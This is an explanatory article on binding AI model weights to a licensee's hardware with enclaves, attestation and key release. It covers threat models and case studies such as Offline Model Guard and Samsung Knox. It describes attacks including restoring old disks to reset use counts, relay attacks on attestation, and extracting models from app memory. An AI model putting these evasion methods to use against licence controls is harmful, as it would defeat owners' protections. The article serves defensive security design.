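# Binding AI model weights to a recipient's hardware and limiting how often they can be used

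## Model weights, enclaves and attestation

Hardware-bound licensing restricts a recipient's copy of an AI model to a particular machine and, if the licence caps its use, to a set number of runs. The model's owner encrypts it and sends it to the recipient. A protected region of the machine's processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or, more loosely, an enclave, decrypts the model, runs it and outputs only the answers. Cloud companies sell enclaves mainly to customers who want to compute on rented machines without trusting the provider's staff. Hardware-bound licensing instead uses the enclave to protect the owner's model from the recipient, who controls the machine.

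### What a copy of the weights gives away

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To run a model, a computer turns the input into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long sequence of multiplications and additions. This leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who can read the file that holds them can copy it to another machine, run it any number of times, retrain it or sell it. A contract limiting the recipient to 500 uses a month lets the owner sue over a breach but doesn't prevent one. Pogorelec (2026) likewise writes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that no technical means enforces the contract once weights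 leave the company that built them.

Ordinary encryption protects the weights file only until the model runs, because the computation needs the unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model). The weights therefore have to be stored somewhere in readable form while the model runs, and their security depends on who can read them there.

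### Three ways to supply a model

A hospital that wants a diagnostic model to read chest scans could use one under three arrangements. In the first, the owner offers the model as an online service and keeps the weights on its own servers or those of its cloud provider. The owner can count, charge for and refuse requests, but the hospital has to send its scans outside the building, and it loses access if the connection fails or the owner withdraws the service. In the second, the owner publishes the weights, and the hospital downloads them and runs the model on its own hardware. The scans stay in the hospital, but the owner has no technical control over how the model is used. In the third, the hospital receives encrypted weights, which an enclave in its own server decrypts. The scans still stay in the hospital, and the decrypted weights do not leave the enclave as long as it is secure.

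Demand for this comes mostly from organisations whose data cannot leave their premises or country. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives patient records as an example, and says that on-premises requirements often leave companies to build their own models or use open ones. Google Cloud describes the same problem for organisations under strict regulatory or sovereignty rules. Turkish banks must keep both systems and data inside the country, and many Brazilian law firms need client data to stay in their own data centres, according to customers in Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Other recipients want to work without a network connection, or want national infrastructure that a foreign supplier cannot switch off. Some want to pay per query, as they would for a service, which is difficult with open weights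 because only the recipient can see how many queries it ran.

Two commercial offerings from 2026 show how far the third arrangement has progressed. In April, Cirrascale (2026), a cloud company, announced that it would deliver Google's Gemini models on-premises, with or without a network connection. The product is a Dell server with eight NVIDIA graphics processors, owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive says the weights are held only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." He also says that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Both claims come from the seller. Customers can pay per seat, at a flat rate per machine, or per token (a word fragment that the model reads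 or writes). Billing per token on a disconnected machine requires a meter on that machine that the customer cannot tamper with.

The other offering is closer to a service. On 2 December Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centres. Infobae notes that Claude had previously run only on servers operated by Anthropic or cloud providers. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS supplies the chips. AWS also deploys and operates the system, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). The hardware isolation was reportedly one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' premises. Because AWS still operates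 the machines, Anthropic has much more assurance than it would if the customer ran them alone.

### Keys, wrapping and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough for a weights file of hundreds of gigabytes, and the usual cipher is AES, but the sender and recipient both need the key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is slow, so people use it for short messages. Key wrapping combines the two methods. The owner encrypts the weights once with an AES key, then encrypts that key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, with the recipient's public key. Digital signatures use a similar pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it.

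A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

### What an enclave does

In the hospital's case the owner needs the hardware to perform four functions: isolation, measurement, attestation and sealing.

Isolation prevents the hospital's own administrators from reading data while it is in use. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor decrypts data from main memory with a key specific to the running workload, computes on it inside the protected region, and encrypts the result before writing it back. An administrator who dumps the server's memory gets encrypted data, even with full control of the operating system. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*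 (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as providing some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Keeping the code secret is optional because, as ANSSI explains, the processor needs an unencrypted program to start it. This is not a major obstacle for the hospital, since the program that runs the model can start unencrypted and fetch the encrypted weights afterwards.

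Measurement establishes which program started. The hardware computes a hash over the software as it loads, and the result identifies that software exactly. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's design, set out the construction. Memory loads in pages, and each page extends a running hash:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ), aᵢ, tᵢ, vᵢ)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384, dᵢ₋₁ the running hash, pᵢ the contents of the page, aᵢ its address, tᵢ its type and vᵢ its access permissions. Each step includes the previous hash, so the final measurement depends on the pages' contents, their addresses and the order in which they load. If a hospital technician adds a line to the program to write the weights to disk, the measurement changes. The measurement doesn't cover anything loaded after the start, including the weights, so the owner relies on the measured program to handle them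 properly.

Attestation lets the owner check the measurement remotely. The AMD chip in the hospital's server produces a report of about a kilobyte containing the measurement, the firmware versions and a chip identifier, and signs it with a key derived from fuses set during manufacture. AMD certifies that key. The owner's server verifies the signature using AMD's certificates, then compares the measurement with the one the owner computed when building the program. If both checks pass, the owner knows that a genuine chip started exactly this program. The program can also include 64 bytes of its own data in the report, usually the hash of a fresh public key. The owner can then wrap the weights key for that public key only, which is the core of the key-release protocol.

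An attestation measurement identifies software but does not show how it behaves, as Asad and colleagues stress. If the owner's program has a flaw that leaks weights, the report will not reveal it. The hospital also has reason to worry, because it is running a stranger's sealed program on patient data. NVIDIA lists both this distrust of the model's supplier and the supplier's distrust of the host. The hospital can compare the attested measurement with that of a program whose source it has inspected, but only if compiling that source produces an identical file each time.

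An enclave's memory is lost when the power goes off. Sealing lets the program encrypt what it will need after a restart, such as the weights key, and store it on the hospital's ordinary disk. *TEEvil* (2019), a paper on renting out online identities through enclaves, explains that on Intel's SGX the sealing key derives from a secret in the chip's fuses and the identity of the enclave. Only the same program on the same chip can derive the key again. The hospital's machine can therefore restart without a network connection and continue reading scans. ANSSI expects cloud customers to prefer the alternative, in which an outside party sends the key after each successful attestation, because they want to move workloads between machines. A licensor instead wants to keep the weights tied to one machine. Sealing by itself does not distinguish an old sealed file from the latest one, which is a problem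 for counting uses.

### The families of hardware

Enclaves differ most in how much they enclose. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an enclave can protect a single process, a container or a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer in software with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, 2022) also compares the main designs by how much they enclose.

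| Hardware | What it isolates | Remote attestation | Typical place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Yes | Servers; formerly also PCs |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the ordinary system | Not built in | Phones and small devices |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Yes | Servers |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Yes | Servers |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Data and computation on the graphics processor | Yes | Servers, beside a CPU enclave |

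With SGX, the developer splits a program in two and puts only the sensitive part in the enclave. That leaves little code to trust, which makes review easier. But SGX works badly for programs that need a lot of memory and does not support graphics processors, so it is a poor fit for large language models.

TrustZone divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reports that Arm has built it into its processors since 2004, mostly for mobile devices. ANSSI does not count it as confidential computing because it has no built-in way to attest to a remote party. It can still protect a small model on a device in the field. An attacker with root access, or full control of the ordinary operating system, can copy any weights stored in the normal world. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a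 runtime that lets unmodified AI programs run in the secure world, where such an attacker cannot reach them. The runtime is also designed for devices that start up without an internet connection and so cannot request a key. TrustZone's strict handling of memory remains a difficulty.

SEV-SNP and TDX enclose an entire virtual machine, so the owner can run existing software without rewriting it but must trust everything inside, including the operating system. On AMD's chips, a separate small processor on the same piece of silicon generates the memory-encryption keys, and the hypervisor cannot access them. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce enclave software, reports that SEV-SNP, like SGX, gives a single measurement, while TDX has five measurement registers, four of which software can update as it runs. An owner licensing to hospitals with both kinds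 of server therefore needs a separate set of expected measurements for each kind.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are physically separate from the main processor (CPU), so the protection has to cover both processors and the connection between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two approaches: the GPU has its own isolation, encryption and attestation, or the designers attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's enclave as an extension of it. NVIDIA's H100 is of the first kind, but Wang and Oswald note that it still needs a CPU enclave such as SEV-SNP or TDX, where the driver software that controls the GPU runs. In confidential mode the H100 also disables its performance counters, because someone watching them could infer what the chip is doing. The hospital therefore needs two protected regions and an encrypted channel between them.

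### Why a TPM is not an enclave

Many computers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and records hashes of the software the machine boots. People often confuse it with an enclave. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* criticizes writers for using the terms interchangeably. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which proposes hardware-bound licensing of weights, lists TPM 2.0 as a trusted execution environment alongside SGX and TrustZone.

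A TPM can hold the weights key and release it only if the hospital's server has booted approved software. But a TPM cannot run arbitrary code. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, it protects only keys, while an enclave also protects data and programs. The server's main processor therefore has to take the key and decrypt the weights into ordinary memory, where anyone who gains control of the operating system can copy them. The boot check does not prevent this for long. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, points out that a TPM secures a system's integrity only until unknown software loads, and that this will happen sooner or later. Some cloud systems use a TPM to help an enclave with measurement and attestation, but the processor that runs the model has to provide the isolation.

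## The threat model: a recipient who owns the machine

A hardware-bound licence involves the owner, the recipient, the chip maker and a key broker. The key broker is a server that checks each attestation and then releases the weights key. It may belong to the owner or to an outside company.

In the hospital's case, the owner has to trust the chip maker completely. If AMD's design has a flaw, or someone at AMD certifies a key that isn't inside a genuine chip, the owner will send the weights to a machine that does not protect them. The owner also has to trust whoever runs the key broker, since that server can release the key to every copy. The owner does not have to trust the hospital, which is the point of the arrangement. The hospital has to trust the chip maker and the owner's program, which will process its patients' scans, and it needs the key broker to stay online for as long as the machine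 needs new keys. The key broker relies on the chip maker's certificates and on the owner's list of approved measurements. A wrong entry in that list could cause the broker to release the key to a program that leaks it.

### Four things a dishonest recipient may want

A dishonest recipient may want to read the weights, run them on another machine, run them more often than the licence allows, or run them for a purpose it forbids. Keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent the other three.

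App companies appear to have reused models licensed to others without reading the weights. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studied Android apps, many of which used face-recognition and similar models bought from specialist vendors. Vendors encrypted their models, and the software could check for a valid licence before it released the decryption key. The study found 60 cases of different companies reusing a model licence. Twelve companies shared one of these licences, which suggested illegal use. To run the model, they needed only the encrypted file and a licence that unlocked it.

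A hospital could exceed its use limit even if the weights stay secret and never leave the right machine. Suppose the licence allows 500 scans a month, and the program saves a sealed count to the disk after each scan. A technician copies the disk on the first of the month and restores the copy on the twentieth. The program then reads a count of zero and allows another 500 scans.

The hospital could also stay within the usage limit and still break the licence. For example, the licence might allow it to use the model only to treat its own patients, but the hospital could also sell readings to an insurer that screens applicants. In both cases the enclave receives a chest scan and returns a reading, and the scan doesn't show who will use that reading.

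An owner who can read the weights can get around every other limit. The program that runs the model on the owner's machine enforces the binding to that machine, the count and any check on requests, and someone who has the weights can run them in a different program that does none of this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other things such a person needs. One is computing power, which RAND estimated at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which an attacker might infer from the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper on open-weight models in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations holding the weights can remove a model's safety behaviour, and that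 the provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. Someone who took weights out of an enclave could change the model in the same way, and the provider would lose the same control.

### How this differs from the cloud

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using confidential computing to protect an AI user's inputs and outputs and using it to protect the model. A bank that rents an enclave from a cloud company wants its data protected from a rogue employee, an intruder or another customer on the same server. The cloud company has little to gain from reading the bank's memory and would lose many customers if it were caught. It also controls who enters the building. The enclave adds protection to a machine whose operator already has good reasons not to read the data.

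Hardware-bound licensing treats the machine's operator as a potential attacker. The hospital has the server on its own premises, where the model's owner cannot see what happens. The hospital controls the operating system, so it can decide when the owner's program starts, what time the ordinary clock shows and whether messages reach the key broker. It also controls the storage, so it can delete the program's files or replace them with older ones. Because it controls the power supply, it can cut the power halfway through a write, or vary the voltage to try to make the processor err. An enclave can encrypt what it stores and sends, but it cannot ensure that the rest of the machine works as the owner intends.

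The hospital also has as much time as it likes, whereas an intruder in a cloud data centre has to act before the provider notices or fixes the flaw. The hospital can copy the encrypted weights and the sealed key today and keep them. If someone works out in 2029 how to read the secret in that chip's fuses, and the hospital still has the chip, it can decrypt the copied weights. Later software updates won't prevent this, because they don't change the copied files.

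### What happened on phones

A recipient can copy a phone app's weights, even if the developer encrypted them, when they are readable in ordinary memory while the model runs. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could download the app, unpack it and copy the model.

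To extract the encrypted models, the researchers built a tool that an attacker could use on their own phone. It ran the app, let the app decrypt its model, and by default copied the block of memory that held the model just before the app freed that memory. This worked on 66% of the protected apps. A few owners had encrypted the model several times or encrypted the code as well, but the researchers still found a readable copy in memory. They had kept the tool simple on purpose, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on the extent of the problem.

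Most phones of the period had TrustZone, but models running inside it could not easily reach the graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with on-device models used for speed. The study therefore measures how well encryption works without an enclave. It is also six years old, and its apps mostly ran small models for jobs such as recognising faces and reading identity cards.

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers on mobile AI by whether they control the inputs, the stored model or the running program. It treats control of the running program as practical when attackers use their own modified device, but as a much stronger assumption when the target is someone else's phone or a hardware-isolated region. A licensed recipient always has its own device, so hardware isolation is the only one of these two obstacles it faces. According to the review, newer tools can find,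 extract and reuse models from apps at scale, although theft is far from trivial when developers use their own encryption and file formats. The review judges existing defences to be partial.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concerned intellectual property, so researchers have worked a good deal on defending against model theft. The review finds that isolation makes attacks harder, but that numerous studies have got around it. Neither review repeats the 2020 count of apps, so it would be wrong to read the 41% as a current figure.

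### A ladder of attackers

Recipients differ widely in skill and money. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by staff, time and budget, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The table roughly matches those resources to five kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | What they can do | RAND attackers with similar resources |
|---|---|---|
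| Ordinary user | Copy files, share a licence, set the clock back | None; below the lowest class |
| Administrator | Dump memory, restore old disks, duplicate virtual machines, block network traffic | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| Person with a soldering iron | Tap the wires between processor and memory, vary the voltage, measure power use | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
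| Funded laboratory | Open the chip, probe its circuits, develop new attacks | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| State | All of this, plus infiltrate or coerce the other parties | From 100 people for a year with $10 million to 1,000 people for years with $1 billion |

Encrypting the weights file keeps ordinary users from reading the weights but, as the phone study found, does not stop an administrator. Enclaves exist mainly to protect against administrators, but one who cannot read the weights can still give the enclave old versions of its files.

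Physical access allows other attacks. Huang and colleagues cite one that used a power monitor to work out the architecture of a model on a phone, without putting any code on the device. It did not recover the weights, but researchers with physical access have also broken enclaves. A funded laboratory can invent new attacks as well as repeat known ones. A state may not need the hospital's machine at all. It could reach the people who run the key broker or make the chip through methods on RAND's list, which includes bribery, extortion, planting job candidates and compromising suppliers.

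RAND's budgets probably understate what a recipient can do. Attackers in its three lower classes start with no access to the organisation, except for the insiders in the third. RAND treats direct physical access and the removal of devices and storage as attacks that someone has to carry out, but a recipient gets both with the delivery. A licensed recipient with $10,000 therefore starts with access that most outsiders with the same budget would struggle to get.

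Attackers can also become more capable without getting richer. A laboratory may need a year to find a way into a particular chip, but once it publishes the method, a person with a soldering iron may be able to follow it. RAND similarly notes that states reuse the tools they have built, so the next attack costs them far less than the first.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, but RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance that at least one will. Suppose an owner licenses a model to 300 hospitals, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting the weights out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice the chances are not independent, because many recipients will have the same chip, so an owner may see no breaks for years and then a method that works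 on most of the machines.

### Which attackers owners plan for

RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 most of their top-priority operations. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) defines SL3 through 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST. The controls address 31 attack methods, and RAND thinks an organisation could implement them in six to twelve months.

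The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two unnamed people, but it is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, which acknowledged that the company's security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A developer that cannot keep a state out of its own servers has little reason to expect a customer's server to keep one out.

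These levels describe the model owner's own systems and do not apply to copies it ships. The RAND (2024) press release for *Securing AI Model Weights* urges companies to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored machines and to reduce the number of people with access. Licensing adds copies on machines that the model owner does not monitor, near people it does not know. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as an attack route. A company could meet all 262 SL3 controls on its own systems and still have a much less secure copy at the hospital.

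RAND's 2024 release lists confidential computing among several measures that companies should prioritise, though RAND's summary of the SL3 controls does not mention it. None of these measures was widely implemented at the time, but RAND thought all were feasible within a year. According to SecurityWeek's description of the 2024 study, a related measure could take five years. It requires hardware that decrypts the weights for processing and never lets the decrypted weights out. The two estimates are compatible if the shorter one refers to existing enclaves on a company's own guarded servers. A licensor needs something closer to the hardware in the five-year estimate, because the enclave at the hospital is unguarded.

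Systems designed to resist states are very different from a server in a hospital. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is written for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strictly partitioned systems, mathematically verified protocols between the partitions, and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A model owner that fears an attack by a state would have to keep the model in such a facility and have the hospital send its scans there. For the hospital's own server, a more realistic aim is to stop attacks by the server's administrators and make a physical attack cost more than the licence it would save.

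## Binding weights to one device

Binding restricts an encrypted model to certain machines. If the hardware works as designed, nobody can run the model or read its weights anywhere else, even with a copy of every file on the licensed machine's disk. Bindings differ in which machines they allow.

### Platform, chip and instance binding

Platform binding lets any genuine chip running approved software use the weights. The key broker checks the chip maker's signature and the measurement, then releases the weights key. If the hospital licenses the model for one server and buys nine more of the same type, all ten can run it. That may be enough for an owner who only wants to keep the weights secret, but not for one who sells a licence for each server.

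Chip binding allows only one processor. The broker also checks that the chip identifier in the attestation matches the one in the licence, and refuses the other nine servers.

Instance binding allows only one running copy of the program. If an administrator starts the program twice on the licensed server, both copies have the same measurement and the same chip identifier. The broker can distinguish them only by a value that each copy creates when it starts, such as a temporary public key. Use limits depend on this distinction because two copies could each keep a separate count.

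| Binding | What the broker checks | Second, identical server | Second copy on the licensed server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Signature, measurement | Runs | Runs |
| Chip | Signature, measurement, chip identifier | Refused | Runs |
| Instance | Signature, measurement, chip identifier, and a public key created at start-up | Refused | Refused |

Current server processors have the identifiers that chip binding needs. AMD's attestation report contains a chip identifier, and Intel's attestation contains a Protected Platform Identifier (PPID). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) states that the PPID is unique to each processor and that every protected virtual machine can read it. A TPM also has a unique key pair, the endorsement key, which its manufacturer installs. That key identifies the TPM, not the processor, so an owner who relies on it needs separate evidence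 that the enclave is in the same machine as the TPM.

### How the weights key reaches the enclave

Attested key release combines the key wrapping and attestation described earlier. For the hospital's server it works as follows.

1. The owner encrypts the weights once with a random AES key, K. Every recipient can download the same file, since it is useless without K.
2. The hospital starts the owner's program in an enclave. The program creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in enclave memory.
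3. The program contacts the key broker, which sends back a nonce, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
4. The program hashes its public key together with the nonce and places the result in the attestation report. The chip signs the report.
5. The broker verifies the signature, compares the measurement and firmware versions with the owner's lists, and compares the chip identifier with the hospital's licence. It also recomputes the hash from the public key and the nonce.
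6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The program recovers K, reads the encrypted file from the disk and decrypts the weights in enclave memory.
8. The program seals K and stores it on the disk for the next start.

The program puts r = H(pk ‖ n) in the report, where pk is the temporary public key, n is the nonce, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The broker replies with Enc(pk, K). The nonce prevents the hospital from reusing an old attestation, perhaps from a version of the program that was later found to leak.

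*Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a similar exchange in which the hash also covers the enclave's measurement. The software in the enclave checks the broker's signature before it accepts any secrets. This protects the hospital from someone on its network posing as the broker and supplying their own key.

The measurement has to cover the program that will hold the weights, which is difficult on shared systems. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a product for licensing a model to customers who run it on their own infrastructure. Several programs run side by side in one protected virtual machine. The hardware measures that machine at launch, before the programs start, so two different programs on it produce the same attestation. If the broker relied on the launch measurement alone,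 any of them could fetch the weights key. The company therefore added a separate identity for each program. Its broker withholds the key from a different program, and from the right program if it was started with different options.

Sealing, the last step, conflicts with instance binding. The same program on the same chip can always open the sealed key, so an administrator who starts two copies gets two working models without contacting the broker. The owner can leave out sealing to allow only one instance, but then the hospital's server cannot read scans after a power cut until it reaches the broker. Allowing offline restarts while limiting the model to one instance requires a way to detect copies, which sealing does not provide.

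### Relaying another machine's attestation

Suppose the hospital writes a program that saves the weights to disk. The broker would refuse this program because it has the wrong measurement. So the hospital also runs the owner's approved program and passes the broker's nonce to it. The approved program returns a valid attestation, which the hospital's program forwards to the broker as its own. This is a relay attack. *PRA-TLS* (2026) defines a version in which the attacker forwards the request to another machine that has the expected software.

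Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) described the same attack on TPMs and named it the cuckoo attack. A manufacturer's certificate proves that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which one. Malware on a user's computer can therefore forward the user's questions to the attacker's TPM. Parno considered using response time to show that the TPM was nearby, but TPMs then took half a second or more to sign, so the extra delay from forwarding would be hard to detect. Cutting the network connection doesn't work either, because an attacker who has extracted the private key from one TPM can give it to the malware in advance.

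The temporary public key makes the relay useless. The hospital's program can forward the approved program's attestation and receive the broker's reply, but it can't decrypt the reply, because the private key is inside the approved enclave. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash in the attestation no longer matches. Tying an attestation to one communication channel this way is called channel binding. This protection depends on the approved program creating the key pair itself. If the program let its caller choose the data in the report, the hospital could insert the hash of its own key.

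The same problem arises when an enclave uses TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) contrasts weak designs, which put only a nonce in the attestation, with robust ones, which also include session data such as the server's certificate. To relay an attestation in a robust design, an attacker needs either the private key behind that certificate or the chip's attestation key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the attestation to the current connection, because attackers who steal a reusable credential can still relay attestations in some designs. This is a reason for licensing systems to create a new key pair at every start instead of keeping one for years.

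Channel binding ensures that the key goes to an approved enclave, but not that the enclave is on the licensed machine. If the hospital has ten genuine servers, it could relay the request from the licensed one to any of the others, so the broker still has to check the chip identifier. An attacker who has extracted an attestation key can forge the whole report, including the identifier and the hash.

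The owner also needs to learn the right identifier. The company that sells the server could record it before delivery, or the broker could accept the first genuine chip that the hospital registers and refuse any others. Parno's user had a harder problem, because she needed to know that the TPM was in the computer in front of her. A licensor who only wants to limit the hospital to one machine can accept any genuine chip, as long as it is always the same one.

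Attestation does not show where the chip is. Rezabek and colleagues link the enclave's attestation to a TPM certified by the cloud provider, so that a customer can check that the machine is in the provider's data centre. They tested the design on Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX. The design assumes that the provider would lose more than it gained by tampering with its own hardware. That assumption does not hold for the hospital, so a TPM certified by the hospital would add nothing. The method could help if the hospital kept its server in a hosting company's building and the owner trusted that company.

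### Offline Model Guard

Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues built a complete protocol of this kind for Arm phones in *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* (2020). Programs inside TrustZone's secure world are only weakly isolated from each other, so the protocol uses SANCTUARY, which creates separate enclaves outside the secure world. SANCTUARY shuts down one of the phone's processor cores, reserves a block of memory for it and restarts the core with only the protected program. TrustZone's memory controller prevents the rest of the phone from accessing that memory.

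In the preparation phase, the enclave starts and sends an attestation to both the user and the model's vendor. The user's copy shows that the program handling their voice is the published one. The vendor derives a symmetric key from the enclave's public key and a nonce, encrypts the model with that key, and sends the encrypted model to the phone, which keeps it in ordinary storage.

In the initialisation phase, the vendor sends the key and the enclave decrypts the model. If the licence has expired, the vendor withholds the key. Each version of the model has its own nonce and therefore its own key, so the key for the current version does not decrypt an old copy of the model.

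In the operation phase, the enclave answers queries without a connection. Between queries, the phone can use the processor core again, while the memory holding the decrypted model stays locked. The published protocol doesn't seal the key, so the vendor has to send it again whenever the enclave restarts. This gives the vendor regular control over the licence, but a phone that restarts on a plane can't use the model until it reconnects.

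Unlike the general protocol, Offline Model Guard encrypts the model separately for each enclave. This adds almost no overhead for the small model in the test. A vendor shipping hundreds of gigabytes to many recipients would do better to encrypt the weights once and wrap the small key for each recipient.

The researchers tested the system on a development board similar to a phone, because phone makers restrict access to TrustZone. The 49-kilobyte model recognised ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". It processed 100 one-second recordings in 379 milliseconds without protection and 387 with it, an increase of about 2%. Its accuracy was 75% in both cases. These times exclude reading from the microphone, which adds switches of about 0.3 milliseconds each. Isolation can therefore add little processing time for a small model on one processor core, but the test provides little evidence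 about large models on graphics processors. The researchers assumed that the attacker controls all the ordinary software but does not attack the hardware.

### Samsung Knox

Samsung released a comparable product, Knox ML Model Protection, in 2021. Samsung's *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* lists support for phones from the Galaxy S10 to the S21, several folding phones, and rugged phones and tablets. Samsung withdrew the product with Android 15, according to its *End of support Knox ML Model Protection*.

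Samsung's *Securing ML models* describes a system that let a developer encrypt a model once and put the same file on every phone. The system created a random root key for each file and derived two keys from it, one to decrypt the model and one to authenticate its usage policy. The file contained the root key, encrypted with the public half of a Model Origin Key. After checking an attestation, Samsung's server encrypted the private half with a key derived from the phone's Device Root Key and sent it to a small program in that phone's TrustZone.

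The documentation describes binding to a platform rather than to one phone. The server wrapped the Model Origin Key separately for each phone, but any supported phone with a valid attestation could get the same key. To bind a model to one phone, the server would have had to check a list of licensed phones before sending the key. Instead, the policy restricted apps by naming each permitted app, its developer's key and its minimum version. An authentication code stopped anyone from replacing the policy with a more permissive one.

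Knox protected the key better than the weights. According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, the TrustZone program derived the decryption key and passed it to a system service outside TrustZone. The service decrypted the model there and sent it to the graphics processor or another accelerator. When an app had finished, the service cleared its own memory, but copies could remain on the graphics processor for some time. Other apps could not read the model, and the phone released the keys only if it had started with trusted firmware. But a user who took control of the operating system after startup would have had a good chance of copying the weights.

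Limited memory helps explain this choice. In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) found that programs in a common TrustZone system had about 7 megabytes of protected memory, while even MobileNet-v2, an image model designed for phones, needed 630. They proposed decrypting one layer at a time inside TrustZone and discarding it before loading the next, which requires repeated decryption. They also assumed that a dishonest user will obtain any decrypted weights that the ordinary operating system can read. Offline Model Guard protects weights even under that assumption, while Knox relied on the phone's operating system staying intact.

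### Repairs, resales and clusters

The hospital's server will change during the licence period. Suppose an administrator copies its disk to an identical server. The encrypted weights are intact, but the sealed key does not open on another processor, so the program requests the weights key from the broker. The broker sends it under platform binding, which gives the hospital two working servers, but refuses under chip binding.

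Whether a licence survives the replacement of a broken mainboard depends on what it is tied to. A technician can usually move a server's processor to a new board. On AMD's chips the attestation key comes from the processor's fuses, so it moves with the processor. Rezabek and colleagues report that Intel's PPID comes from the platform's registration with Intel, so the owner needs to know whether a new board leads to a new registration and a new identifier. A licence tied to a TPM usually stops working when the board is replaced, because the TPM is on the old board.

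If the processor fails, the hospital needs a licence for a new one. The model's owner can't tell remotely whether the old processor has failed or is working in another building with a copy of the sealed key. The owner could ask for the old processor back before issuing a new licence, or issue only permissions that expire.

A resold server keeps its processor, its identifier and, unless someone wipes the disk, its sealed key. The model will run for the buyer, and nothing in the attestation changes. The model's owner could make the program require a password or smart card, but the hospital could sell that too. Chip binding therefore enforces a licence for a machine, and a licence for the hospital also needs a contract and some way to end permission when the hospital no longer has the server.

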